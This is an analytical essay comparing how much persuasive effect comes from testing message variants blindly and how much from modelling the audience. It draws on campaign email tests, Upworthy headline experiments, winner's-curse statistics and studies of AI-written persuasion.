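# Blind variant selection and audience modelling: how much persuasion each one yields

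## What is being compared, and how persuasion is measured

Persuasion is communication that aims to change what people believe or do. Charities, advertisers and political campaigns try to persuade millions of people at a time, and they have two broad ways to improve. In blind variant selection, the persuader writes several variants of a message, measures how people react to each, and keeps whichever scores best, without explaining why it works or for whom. In audience modelling, the persuader uses beliefs or data about the audience to decide what to say. Most large operations do some of both, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes.

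Barack Obama's 2012 re-election campaign did both. Most of the $690 million it raised online came from fundraising emails, and after the election the staff told Bloomberg Businessweek (2012) how they had chosen them. About twenty writers produced drafts. Analysts tested as many as 18 variations at a time and then sent the winner to tens of millions of subscribers. The subject line "I will be outspent" beat 17 others and raised more than $2.6 million. The staff could pick a winner without knowing why it worked. They used to bet on the results, and Amelia Showalter, who ran digital analytics, recalled that "we were so bad at predicting what would win".

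The campaign also profiled its donors. According to ProPublica's *Message Machine Starts Providing Answers*, many emails asked for $3, but others asked some earlier donors for $500 and asked people who had given more than $2,000 in 2008 to match that sum. The campaign started from a belief about who could afford what and wrote its requests to fit. Messages could also differ slightly between voters in swing states and voters in safe ones.

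Comparing the best letter with the worst overstates how much the campaign gained from testing. Nonprofit Quarterly relayed that the worst letters in the tests brought in only 15 or 20 percent as much as the best, a five- to sevenfold gap. Without tests, the campaign would have sent a middling letter, or whichever one the senior staff liked, rather than the worst one every time. Some of the gap between any winner and any loser is also luck.

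### Where intelligence comes in

"Blind" describes only how variants are chosen. Intelligence can go into writing the variants, choosing among them, and modelling the individual who will read them. Skilled people wrote the Obama emails, and either skilled people or a language model wrote the variants in nearly every other dataset on the subject. For example, the nine one-line charity appeals that Horn and Karlan (2018) tested on eBay shoppers in *Intuitive Donating* drew on economists' theories of why people give. A competent writer already has a general idea of what readers respond to, and a language model has picked up something similar from human text. The data therefore show what selection adds to competent writing, not what it would achieve with random text, which is presumably very little because nearly every candidate would be gibberish.

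Human judgement has its poorest record in choosing between variants. *No Substitute for the Real Thing* studied one nonprofit's appeals to earlier donors, in which another funder matched each donation. Donors gave less when the appeal credited them with the matched money as well as their own, although economic theory and a group of experts had both predicted that they would give more. A second field experiment found the same. This evidence comes from only one nonprofit, but *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* (Kohavi, Tang and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar pattern at Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft. About two-thirds of promising ideas there failed to improve the intended metric, and 80–90% failed in well-tuned products such as search engines. Those ideas were mostly changes to products, not persuasive messages, but the people proposing them had plenty of data about their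 users. A persuader who can measure reactions does not need to be good at predicting which message will work.

Modelling an individual, or a small group of similar individuals, is called personalisation, or microtargeting among political consultants. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two experiments that separate personalisation from the quality of the writing. Each participant saw six social media posts for six cancer charities and divided a ten-cent bonus among the charities and themselves. A human wrote three of the posts, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 wrote the other three. In each set of three, one post was generic, one was tailored to the participant's own group by age, gender, politics and religiosity, and one was tailored to a different group.

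The model's posts drew a slightly larger share of the bonus than the human posts in both experiments, with 14.2% against 12.7% in the first and 13.3% against 10.5% in the second. Personalised posts had a significant advantage over generic ones only in the second experiment, where they drew 13.7% against 11.1%. That experiment reused the model's posts but took its human ones from laypeople, who wrote for people like themselves. These gains are shares of a fixed ten cents, so a post that does well may simply take money from the charity next to it. The experiments cannot show how much more people would give if they saw one appeal alone.

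In practice the three places overlap. Obama's staff noticed that ugly formatting kept winning, asked themselves how to make the emails uglier still, and came up with yellow highlighting. By then, the people creating the variants had a theory of the audience. The Wikimedia Foundation, which raises money for Wikipedia, holds focus groups and surveys alongside hundreds of tests a year. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Wikimedia Lets Donor Research Guide Its Online Fundraising* (2015) reports that in 2013 some readers commented that they had meant to give but forgot by the time they had scrolled through the article. These comments gave the fundraisers the idea for a tab that followed the reader down the page, and they used a test to decide whether to keep it. Donations rose by 15 percent.

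### From pure testing to live conversation

The basic tool of blind selection is the A/B test, in which software shows variants to people at random and the experimenter compares the outcomes. *Bias Variance Tradeoff in Analysis of Online Controlled Experiments* (2020) gives the usual reason for randomizing, which is that it balances everything else between the groups, so only the variant or noise can explain a difference. Reducing the noise takes many people. Kohavi and colleagues point out that detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many users, and that the big technology companies commonly expose more than a million users to a single experiment.

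An A/B test keeps showing the weaker variant until the test ends. A bandit is an algorithm that shows better-performing variants more often while still testing the others. One common kind, Thompson sampling, uses the results so far to estimate the probability that each variant is the best, and shows each one with that probability. The risk is that a good variant does badly early on by chance and is then rarely shown.

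A contextual bandit also uses facts about each person. Athey, Byambadalai and colleagues (2022), in *Contextual Bandits in a Survey Experiment on Charitable Giving*, used one to decide which charity to show to whom, based on survey answers, and then asked people how they felt about donating to it. Greenpeace was the best single charity to show everyone. Showing liberals Planned Parenthood instead raised their average response by 7.2%, and showing conservatives the National Rifle Association raised theirs by 2.6%. The outcome was hypothetical, and the gains were modest for such polarising causes. The algorithm had no theory of liberals or conservatives, but it used data about the people it was addressing, so by the definition above it was modelling its audience rather than selecting blindly.

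Other methods fall between the bandit and full personalisation. A persuader can train a reward model on past reactions to predict how well a new message will do, then use it to screen thousands of drafts that no one has seen. The persuader can also write one message per group, or one per person. Live conversation, in which the persuader hears an objection and answers it, is at the far end of the range. A particular conversation happens only once, so an experimenter can't A/B test it, but can test the speaker or the instructions the speaker follows.

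### What the experiments count

Clicks are the easiest outcome to collect. The click-through rate is the number of clicks divided by the number of times the item appeared on a screen. *User Response Prediction in Online Advertising* (2021) defines the conversion rate as the share of visitors who go on to take the action the advertiser wanted. The two rates can differ widely. *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025) describes a field experiment on X that used four ads to try to change which accounts people followed. The ads appeared 28,582 times and drew 296 clicks, a rate of 1.04%, which is about normal for the platform. But they failed as persuasion, because users had to click before following anyone, so the share who followed could not exceed 1.04% and was probably lower. *Ecological Evaluation of Persuasive Messages Using Google AdWords* (2012) also warns that one message may draw fewer clicks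 than another and still convert more people.

Clicks, views, time spent and likes all count as engagement. Persuasion, in the strict sense, is a change of belief or behaviour. Caffier and colleagues recorded both likes and donations, and the two correlated only weakly, at 0.26 in one experiment and 0.31 in the other. That is reason enough not to treat likes as a measure of donations, but it does not settle whether the most-liked post would also raise the most money. The correlations come from single reactions, which are noisy, and averages over many readers might correlate more strongly.

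Even donations can be measured in more than one way, by the number of gifts or by the amount given. When Wikimedia suggested a $3 gift, the number of donations rose 40 percent but the money raised rose only 20 percent. On eBay, mentioning scientific evidence made shoppers very slightly more likely to give but lowered the average amount. A persuader may therefore keep different variants depending on whether they select for the number of gifts or their size.

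Experimenters mostly measure changes in belief by asking people what they think. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) had people mark their view on a scale from 0 to 100, then either talk with Google's Gemini 3 Pro or read a set of cards, and then mark it again. Political studies ask about vote intention in much the same way. Respondents give up nothing by answering such questions, so Akbulut and colleagues then asked for a commitment in principle, followed by one involving money.

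A gain in persuasion can be reported in absolute or relative terms. If 1.0% of the people who get a charity's letter donate, and a new version raises that to 1.5%, the absolute gain is 0.5 percentage points (pp) and the relative gain is 50%. A shift from 50 to 50.5 on an attitude scale is also 0.5 pp, but a relative gain of only 1%. Clicks and donations start from very low rates, so their relative gains tend to look very large. Varoon Bashyakarla of the non-profit Tactical Tech reports that more than 500 tests over 20 months raised the Obama campaign's donation rate by 29% and its sign-up rate by 161%. Neither figure can be converted to pp without the starting rates.

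The size of a gain also depends on the baseline. After adjusting for charity and week, Horn and Karlan estimate that on eBay a line about low overheads drew 2.87 donations per thousand purchases and the weakest line drew 1.55, a gap of 0.13 pp, or about 85%. The best line's lead is only 0.05 pp, or 20%, over the average of the nine lines, which is closer to what a persuader who doesn't test would get. Over the experiment's 38.9 million purchases, that smaller lead would still have meant around 19,000 extra donations of a little over a dollar each. The baseline matters in belief studies too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, lists an experiment in which AI-written text moved opinion on policy issues by 9 pp and human-written text by 8 pp, so the AI's effect is 9 pp on its own but 1 pp relative to human-written text.

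### Why it matters, and what "dangerous" could mean

If scale and feedback are enough for harmful persuasion, the capability is already widespread. Kohavi and colleagues put the marginal cost of an online experiment near zero and count more than 20,000 a year at each of three companies. Tactical Tech writes that Donald Trump's 2016 campaign reportedly ran 40,000 to 50,000 variants on a given day. If harmful persuasion requires modelling the listener, the risk instead grows as AI systems become more capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that persuasiveness rises by about 1.8 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model, though that rise could come from better writing as easily as from better understanding of the reader.

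Where safeguards belong depends partly on whether persuasion comes mainly from selection or from audience modelling. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as the Georgetown research centre CSET summarises it, requires providers always to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025) found the wording too abstract and asked for it to name concrete threats, such as personalised political ads and synthetic voice calls that discourage people from voting. Both approaches place the duty on the model's provider. If selection accounts for most of the persuasion, though, someone with a mediocre model and an advertising account could do much of the same harm.

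How dangerous a method is depends on more than the size of its effect. In one study in the safety report's table, a short conversation with an AI system lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 percentage points, and the effect was still there two months later. That effect was large and lasting, but the researchers were using it to correct false beliefs. Danger also depends on whether the persuader relies on falsehood or, more broadly, on bypassing the listener's reasoning, which is how Akbulut and colleagues distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion. They treat manipulation as a harm even when it fails, and count a further harm when it succeeds and leaves the person worse off. In their experiments, with 10,101 participants, the frequency of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how far people changed their minds, so counting tactics is not a reliable way to measure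 effect. Selecting variants by clicks or donations does not take truth into account, so a false variant will be chosen if it scores best.

The comparison also depends on reach and cost. A message that gets an extra 0.1% of ten million people to act moves 10,000 of them, while one that gets an extra 10% of a thousand people to act moves 100. But someone has to distribute the message to those ten million people, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that distribution often costs more than producing the content. Testing also requires an audience. A presidential campaign with tens of millions of email addresses has already paid for one, unlike a newcomer with a language model.

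## How much picking the best variant can gain in theory

Suppose a persuader has written n variants of a message and will send one of them to everybody. Each variant has a true average effect, such as the number of percentage points by which it raises support for a policy. The standard deviation of these effects is the between-message spread, τ. If the effects follow a normal distribution, about two-thirds of the variants lie within one τ of the mean across variants, and about 2% lie more than two τ above it. The gain from selection is the best variant's effect minus this mean, which is the effect a persuader can expect from picking at random.

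### The best of n variants

The best variant's effect is below some value x only if all n effects are below x. If F(x) is the chance that a single variant falls below x, and the variants are independent, then the chance that all of them do is F(x)ⁿ. This is the probability distribution of the best variant's effect, and its mean is what the persuader can expect to get. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018), which uses the same argument to compare machine-learning models, shows that for normal effects with mean μ the answer always has the form

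μ + c(n)·τ

where c(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. No simple exact formula exists for c(n), but a computer can work it out. Gwern, in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, tabulates it as 1.54 for 10 variants and 2.51 for 100. For 1,000 variants, an approximation from *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives 3.24.

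If the average effect is 1 pp and τ is 0.5 pp, the best of 10 variants moves people by 1.77 pp, the best of 100 by 2.25 pp and the best of 1,000 by 2.62 pp. Going from 10 variants to 1,000 only about doubles the gain over the average variant, from 0.77 to 1.62 pp. Another hundredfold increase, to 100,000, would add about a third more. Gwern's calculations go as far as ten billion variants, where c(n) is only 6.4.

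Very good variants are extremely rare under a normal distribution. The chance that a variant lands more than x standard deviations above the mean shrinks roughly as e^(−x²/2). To expect one such variant among n, that chance has to be about 1/n, which puts x near √(2 ln n). Because x grows with the square root of a logarithm, even a large increase in n usually raises it only slightly.

*Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) proves that the same expression is also a strict upper limit. For any positive number δ, with each effect measured from the mean, the exponential of δ times the largest effect can't exceed the sum of the corresponding exponentials for all n effects, because the largest is one of them. Each term in that sum averages e^(δ²τ²/2). Taking logarithms then shows that the expected maximum is at most (ln n)/δ + δτ²/2, and choosing δ to minimise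 this bound gives τ√(2 ln n). The limit is loose for small n. For ten variants it is 2.15τ, while the true value is 1.54τ.

This proof doesn't assume that the variants are independent, so the limit also holds for related ones. Picking the best of several related variants usually gains less than picking the best of as many independent ones. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018) cites Slepian's lemma, by which one set of normal variables has a smaller expected maximum than another if its variables are closer together, pair by pair. If a hundred variants are ten ideas, each reworded ten times to little effect, the best of them gains about as much as the best of ten independent variants.

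### Noise and the winner's curse

A real persuader sees only estimates of the true effects. Let s be the standard error of each estimate, the typical error from testing on a limited number of people. These errors are independent of the true effects, so the variances add. The estimates therefore have a spread of √(τ²+s²), and the winner appears to have an effect of μ + c(n)·√(τ²+s²).

Part of its lead is luck. Azevedo, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors*, give the standard correction for normal effects. The best guess at a variant's true effect is a weighted average of its test result and the mean of all such variants. The weight on the result is τ²/(τ²+s²), the share of the variation in results that comes from real differences. Applying that weight to the winner's apparent lead gives its expected true effect:

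μ + c(n)·τ²/√(τ²+s²)

With a mean of 1 pp, ten variants, and τ and s both at 0.5 pp, the winner's measured effect is 2.09 pp on average, but its true effect is only about 1.54 pp. Half of its apparent lead over the average variant is noise. This overestimate is called the winner's curse. Even if all ten variants were equally good, the winner would still look 0.77 pp better than average.

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate two versions of the winner's curse. The selective curse is the winner's estimated effect minus its true effect, which averages 0.54 pp in this example. The global curse is the winner's estimated effect minus the true effect of the best variant in the set, which averages 0.32 pp. The difference, 0.22 pp, is the persuader's average loss from sometimes choosing the wrong variant, which they call regret.

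Only the regret loses the persuader votes or donations. If every variant had the same number of test subjects, the correction shrinks all the results by the same proportion, so the winner doesn't change. Berman and colleagues likewise find in simulations that the uncorrected results do well at minimising regret, while the best way to correct the estimate depends on how much the variants differ. A persuader can get an unbiased estimate by testing the winner again on new people. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) calls large-scale replication prohibitively expensive and instead shrinks results using the typical effects seen in past tests.

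The winner's curse matters a great deal for anyone reading other people's success stories, because people mostly talk about the tests that won. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, re-examined a published claim, based on 919 visits, that rounding the corners of a website's buttons raised clicks by 55%. Their three tests, each with around two million users or more, estimated gains of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of them statistically significant. Vermeer, Kohavi and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse*, report eight such replications covering four popular design changes. All eight effects were substantially smaller than earlier claims. Two were significant in the expected direction and one in the opposite direction.

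### How many people a test needs

If people's answers on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 30 points, the average of m answers has a standard error, s, of 30/√m. Reducing s to 0.5 takes (30/0.5)² = 3,600 people per variant, or 36,000 for ten variants. A control group that sees no message would help estimate the size of the effects, but you don't need one to choose the best variant, because any error in its average shifts all ten estimates equally.

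The standard advice is to test far more people. Kohavi and colleagues recommend a rule of thumb of 16σ²/δ² people per variant, where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. For σ = 30 and δ = 0.5, that is 57,600 people per variant. A test of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.5 pp at the 5% significance level.

A persuader choosing between ten equally cheap emails doesn't need that assurance. Confusing two variants of nearly equal quality does little harm, and a clearly better variant tends to stand out even in a noisy test. Azevedo and colleagues give the example of a firm with 1,000 business units, whose new ideas lower revenue by 5% on average. The conventional calculation gives a test size of 890 units. If a test in all 1,000 would cost 1% of revenue, the most profitable size is about 110. The firm can expect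 to gain 0.16% of revenue from the smaller test and lose about 0.5% from the conventional one.

The size of the audience still limits how many variants are worth testing. The table shows the same 36,000 people divided among different numbers of variants, with τ at 0.5 pp and the outcome's standard deviation at 30 points.

| Variants | People per variant | Noise s (pp) | Winner's apparent lead over the average (pp) | Winner's true lead (pp) |
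|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18,000 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 3,600 | 0.50 | 1.09 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 1,800 | 0.71 | 1.62 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 360 | 1.58 | 4.16 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 36 | 5.00 | 16.3 | 0.16 |

With 1,000 variants, the winner appears 16 pp better than average but is only 0.16 pp better. A language model can write 1,000 variants for next to nothing, but with this audience the persuader would do better to test ten or twenty. A bandit algorithm, or a tournament that drops weak variants early, would use the same people more efficiently, so the table understates what a well-designed test could achieve with many variants. With a hundred times the audience, or 3.6 million people, testing 300 variants would give a true lead of about 1.26 pp.

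The standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome depends on the rate, and if about 1% of recipients donate, it is about 10 percentage points instead of 30. But the differences between appeals are also much smaller, and measuring each donation rate to within 0.05 percentage points takes about 40,000 people per variant.

### What perfect personalisation would add

So far everyone gets the same message. Now suppose a variant's effect also differs between kinds of people, and let ω be the standard deviation of that extra part. The variants' effects on any one kind of person then have a standard deviation of √(τ²+ω²). A persuader who knew all these effects could send each kind of person the variant that works best on them, which raises the maximum gain from c(n)·τ to c(n)·√(τ²+ω²).

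The ceiling for perfect personalisation is √(1+(ω/τ)²) times the ceiling for picking the best single variant, whatever the number of variants. Personalisation therefore adds about 12% to the gain from selection if ω is half of τ, and 41% if they are equal. In the running example without noise, the best single variant gains 0.77 pp over the average variant. Personalisation raises that gain to 0.86 pp when ω is 0.25 and to 1.09 pp when ω is 0.5. Since the average variant already delivers 1 pp, the total effect increases by 5% and 18% respectively.

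Personalisation adds little when ω is small because spreads combine as squares, so an ω half the size of τ contributes only a quarter as much variance. But extra variants bring diminishing returns, so a blind selector may find it hard to catch up by testing more. To match perfect personalisation with ten variants, a blind selector would need about 15 variants if ω is half of τ and about 42 if they are equal. To match it with 100 variants, the blind selector would need about 240 and 3,000 in the same two cases.

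These ceilings assume that the variants are independent, that the persuader knows every effect exactly, and that the audience contains many kinds of people. The last assumption matters because, with few kinds, the variant that does best overall probably also happens to suit those kinds well, so blind selection gets some of the gain from ω. With two equally common kinds and ω equal to τ, the advantage of personalisation falls from 41% to about 15%.

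Perfect knowledge is the most generous assumption, because a real persuader has to estimate each group's best variant from test results. If the 36,000 test subjects are split among ten variants and ten kinds of people, each combination gets only 360 people. With τ and ω both at 0.5 pp, a persuader who picks each group's winner from that group's results alone would gain about 0.44 pp, less than the 0.58 pp from sending everyone the overall winner. The best statistical combination of group and overall results would gain about 0.62 pp, so personalisation adds 7% to the gain from sending everyone the overall winner.

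Real data can fail to support even two groups of responders. *The Resolution of Causal Heterogeneity* (2026) analyses an experiment with a men's and a women's marketing campaign. Its main analysis distinguishes two or three groups, but when the outcome is spending, the data support only one. The experiment was too noisy to separate people by how their spending responded, so those responses may still have differed.

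The comparison leaves out a major advantage of audience modelling because it holds the set of variants fixed and covers only who should get which. A persuader who understands the audience may write better variants, which raises μ, or may answer a listener's objection with a message that was never in the set. If understanding the audience raised the average variant by 0.54 pp, it would add as much persuasion as the whole noisy ten-variant test. No formula gives the likelihood of that. Even τ and ω have to be estimated from data, such as campaigns' own tests of political advertisements and experiments that fit messages to people.

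### When a few variants are far better than the rest

Outstanding variants are almost impossible under a normal distribution, but variant effects may not be normally distributed. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020) ask in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* how a firm should test its ideas when a few might be far better than the others. In a fat-tailed distribution, the chance of an effect larger than x falls only as a power of x, roughly x^(−α), instead of exponentially. A smaller α means fatter tails and more extreme winners.

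For such a fat-tailed distribution, the expected effect of the best of n variants grows roughly as n^(1/α). A hundredfold increase in variants multiplies the gain by about 4.6 if α is 3 and by about 35 if α is 1.3. For normally distributed effects, the same increase, from 10 to 1,000 variants, only about doubles the gain.

The tails also affect how large each test should be. *A/B Testing*, the earlier draft by Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018), explains why the dividing line is α = 3. A firm that runs small tests with m users each, and adopts only ideas that score at least five standard errors above zero, will catch nearly every idea whose true effect exceeds about seven standard errors. That threshold falls as 1/√m, and the total value of the ideas beyond it is proportional to m^((α−1)/2). The value of one more user is therefore proportional to m^((α−3)/2). If α is below 3, the first few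 users are the most valuable, and the firm should run many small tests. If α is above 3, a tiny test is nearly worthless, and a firm with few users should concentrate them on a few ideas.

Azevedo and colleagues estimated α from 1,466 tests on Microsoft's search engine Bing. The main metric was the share of searches in which users found what they were looking for. Measured changes in this share had a standard deviation of 0.063%, but the best idea raised it by 1.5%, about 24 standard deviations. For this and three other short-run metrics, the estimates of α ran from 0.84 to 1.32, which means extremely fat tails. Bing's tests had about 20 million users on average, and they calculate that tests with 1 million users each would have captured 75% of the value. Spreading the same users over 20% more ideas would have raised the total gain by about 18%.

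For two long-run metrics, α came out at about 4, on the other side of the dividing line. Bing's engineers consider these metrics more important but rarely manage to change them. All six metrics measure how people use a search engine, not what they believe, so the data can't establish whether the effects of persuasive messages have fat tails. On a 0–100 scale, the tails have to end, because no message can move a person past 100.

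Fat tails also weaken the winner's curse for the most extreme results. With normal effects, the correction shrinks every result by the same proportion. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) shows that with tails like Bing's, modest results should shrink almost to nothing, since most are luck, while outliers should hardly shrink. This holds only if the experiment worked properly. Kohavi and colleagues describe a Wikimedia test in which rounding the corners of the donation box appeared to cut donations by 15%. The staff found that implausible and called in a statistician, who noticed that a bug had left the two groups badly unbalanced in size. Faults like this can make the tails look fatter than they are, so the Bing analysis excluded every test with signs of trouble.

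Fat tails favour blind selection over modelling if, say, one message in a thousand works very well on nearly everyone, because a persuader can find that message by testing and personalisation adds little. If the extreme effects occur only for particular kinds of people, averaging over the whole audience hides them, and the persuader would need to know which people to look at.

### Repeated rounds of selection

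After one test, a persuader can write new variants based on the winner, test those, and repeat. Animal breeders have long done the same with livestock. They predict the result with the breeder's equation, R = h²·S, where R is the improvement in the next generation's average, h² (heritability) is the share of the measured variation that offspring inherit, and S is how far the chosen parents exceed the average on the measured trait.

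For messages, S is the winner's apparent lead, c(n)·√(τ²+s²). If new variants inherit all of the winner's true effect, h² is τ²/(τ²+s²). Multiplying S by h² gives c(n)·τ²/√(τ²+s²), the same true gain as before. The next round starts from this gain.

Under those conditions, several small rounds would increase the effect more than a single large test. Five rounds of ten variants, with τ and s staying at 0.5 pp, would raise it from 1 pp to 3.7 pp, while one round of fifty variants with the same number of people would raise it to only 1.8 pp. This is because each new round adds 0.54 pp, while each extra variant within a round adds less than the one before. But rewrites probably won't keep all of the winner's advantage, since some of it may depend on an exact phrase. If they keep half, each round raises the average of the new variants by 0.27 pp.

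Repeated selection also uses up variation. Breeders who select for the same trait long enough often reach a plateau, and one cause is that no useful genetic differences remain. Variants of a winning email are likely to become more alike with each round, especially when the same writer or model produces them. If τ shrinks by 30% per round while the noise stays the same, the five rounds gain 2.15 pp instead of 3.7 pp, and further rounds can't raise the total above about 2.2 pp. The persuader then needs a new idea, which might come from another writer, from chance or from a better understanding of the audience.

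Ceilings have a similar effect. A message can't win over people who already agree, and after the easy improvements are made, the rest tend to be small. Kohavi and colleagues cite Airbnb's search team, which ran 250 experiments in a year and a half and raised the booking site's conversion rate by a total of 6%. The average successful experiment added 0.3%, which implies that only about twenty succeeded. The programme was worthwhile, but its gains did not compound steadily across all 250 experiments.

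Audiences can also change after a test. An informal subject line, for example, may stand out only until other senders copy it. A second form of the breeders' equation accounts for this by giving the gain per round as c(n)·r·τ, where r is the correlation between a variant's score and its true effect on the outcome that matters. In the running example, noise alone reduces r to 0.71. If variants' effects during the test correlate at only 0.5 with their effects when the campaign sends the message, r falls to 0.35 and the gain from a round drops from 0.54 to 0.27 pp. The same calculation applies when a persuader selects on clicks to change votes. If a variant's effect on clicks has no correlation with its effect on votes, r is zero and no number of rounds will change the votes.

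## What headline, website and advertisement tests show about clicks

The gain from selection depends on how much variants really differ, and one of the largest public records of such differences comes from news headlines. Upworthy, an American publisher, tested several versions of the headline and image for every article it published. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) released the results of 32,487 of these experiments, covering 150,817 variants, in *The Upworthy Research Archive*. Upworthy's software assigned visitors to those variants about 538 million times between January 2013 and April 2015.

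### How Upworthy ran its tests

Upworthy's editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story, and they tested the most promising ones, usually about four, according to *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023). Each variant was a "package" of a headline, an image and sometimes a short text. When a visitor opened a page on the site, the software placed a randomly chosen package on it and recorded whether the visitor clicked on the package. Some packages sat at the bottom of the page, so some visitors counted in a test never saw the headline. Editors followed the results on a dashboard, stopped the test when they felt they had seen enough, and usually published the winner across the site, though they sometimes published a different version.

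Upworthy's tests had no control group, so the natural baseline is the average click rate of several headlines that professionals had already shortlisted. This is the rate the publisher could have expected from picking one at random.

Random assignment in Upworthy's tests probably failed from 25 June 2013 to 10 January 2014. A scholar noticed that some tests had shown their variants in suspiciously unequal numbers. Matias (2024) thinks the most likely cause is a fault in the cache, a service that stores copies of web pages to cope with bursts of traffic. The cache seems to have stored a page with one variant, served that copy to everybody until it expired, and then done the same with the next variant. A variant could then win because of when it ran. Upworthy's staff believed that a popular article about a celebrity could fill the site with that celebrity's fans for a day, and those fans might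 click on different things from the next day's visitors.

The fault may affect 22% of the tests. On its website, the Upworthy Research Archive team discourages researchers from using tests from that period to confirm hypotheses. The groups that had already published causal findings repeated their analyses without the suspect tests, and none of their findings changed materially.

### How far ahead the winners are

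Some winning headlines had far higher click rates than their rivals. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) analyses the 17,681 tests that compared only headlines. In one example, a headline offering a cartoon for anyone "afraid of gay people" got 120 clicks from 4,155 impressions (2.9%). The alternative, which told readers that having an older brother made them more likely to be gay, got 41 clicks from 4,080 impressions (1.0%), a difference that chance would almost never produce.

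Smaller gaps are harder to interpret because half a billion impressions, split among 150,817 variants, leave few for each. Suppose four equally good headlines each have a click-through rate of 1.39%, the average in Robertson and colleagues' data, and 3,117 impressions, the median in the archive. The standard error of each measured rate is then about 0.21 percentage points. On average, the highest measured rate will beat the mean by 0.22 percentage points, a relative lead of about 16%, by chance alone.

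Robertson and colleagues print the results of four tests as illustrations. In the three tests with four headlines, the winners beat the average of their set by 29%, 21% and 28%. If those headlines had the median number of impressions, luck alone would produce average leads of 22%, 25% and 20%. The remaining test had two headlines, with click-through rates of 0.92% and 0.21%, and that difference is almost certainly real. The four tests are not a random sample, but they give reason to doubt that a 25% lead reflects a real difference of that size.

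The correction from the previous section gives a rough estimate of how much of a typical measured lead is real. If the measured lead averaged 20% over many four-headline tests of this size, the true lead would average only about 8%. If it averaged 30%, the true lead would be about 22%. The estimate is so sensitive to the measured average because the noise is about as large as the differences the editors were trying to detect.

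The readily quoted figures for winners' leads include this noise. Poynter, a journalism institute, reports results from the analytics firm Chartbeat, which ran about 10,000 tests for more than 100 publishers. In tests of two headlines, the winner did about 25% better. Among publishers who tried six, the winner did 2.6 times as well as the average. These figures are hard to reconcile, because if two headlines typically differ by 25% and click rates are roughly normally distributed, the best of six should beat the average by about 25%, not 160%. Perhaps the publishers who tested six headlines gave each one very little traffic, wrote more varied ones, or had a few that did exceptionally well. Whatever the reason, writing four more headlines is unlikely to be enough to get 2.6 times the clicks.

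Coey and Hung (2022), in *Empirical Bayes Selection for Value Maximization*, come closer to a corrected figure. They took the two most-shown packages from each of 4,677 Upworthy tests and estimated the distribution of true differences that would produce the measured ones. A normal distribution fitted badly because the data had fatter tails. Fatter tails might seem to favour testing many variants in the hope of finding a rare, outstanding one.

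There are two reasons for caution. The analysis includes only packages with at least 100 clicks, which at the median number of impressions requires a click-through rate above 3%, more than twice the average. The fat tails could also come from mixing different stories. If click-through rates differ by 1 pp between headlines for a popular story and by 0.1 pp between headlines for a dull one, pooling them produces fat tails even when the rates for each story follow a normal distribution. An editor choosing a headline for one story can't benefit from those tails.

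Upworthy's editors sometimes tested the same headline again, so the company could have directly measured the true leads of winning headlines. The archive contains some of these repeat tests.

Correcting for noise can also change which variant a persuader should choose if some variants have had more traffic than others, as constantly happens in a bandit. In *Shrinkage Estimators in Online Experiments* (2019), a Thompson sampling bandit typically showed the best variant 5% to 10% more often when it used corrected estimates.

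A real difference in click-through rate between headlines may not last. In *TEA-Time*, Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026) sorted Upworthy's headlines into 50 clusters of similar meaning. A typical cluster's click-through rate changed by about 15% of its average from one month to the next. They tried to predict how the difference between two clusters in one month would carry over to the rest of 2014, using other evidence from the archive to adjust for changes over time. Predictions from the better of their two methods had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual differences for one pair of clusters, but −0.87 for the other pair, meaning that the predictions tended to rise when the actual difference fell.

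News publishers can mostly ignore this drift because an article is out of date within a day or two, but it matters more to a campaign that wants to reuse a winning line for months. Upworthy's headline style seems to have become less effective over time. Robertson and colleagues found that its later stories drew fewer clicks than its early ones, and they suggest that the headlines worked best while they were new to readers. Other publishers had copied the style by then, and in 2016 Facebook changed its news feed to show such headlines less often.

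### What the winners have in common

If a few rules explained why some headlines get more clicks, a writer could learn them and stop testing. Robertson and colleagues looked for one such rule in 12,448 tests, filtered from an initial 22,743. They counted positive and negative words with a standard dictionary and compared headlines for the same story. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, and each additional positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

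These are relative changes. At the average click rate of 1.39%, a negative word adds about 0.03 percentage points, or three clicks per 10,000 impressions. A writer would need about eight negative words in a 15-word headline to get a 20% lead this way. The negative words themselves may not cause the increase, because Upworthy's software randomized only which headline each visitor saw. A writer who put "awful" in a headline may have changed other things about it too.

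Robertson and colleagues report effect sizes for headlines rather than the share of variation explained, but a rough calculation suggests that negative words explain a tiny share. An increase of one standard deviation in the proportion of negative words raised the odds of a click by 1.5%. If the true click-through rates of headlines for the same story have a standard deviation of 10% of their average, negative words explain about 2% of the variance, and if it is 20%, about 0.6%. Longer headlines also got more clicks. Length had a larger coefficient than negative words and would explain about 16% and 4% of the variance in the same two cases.

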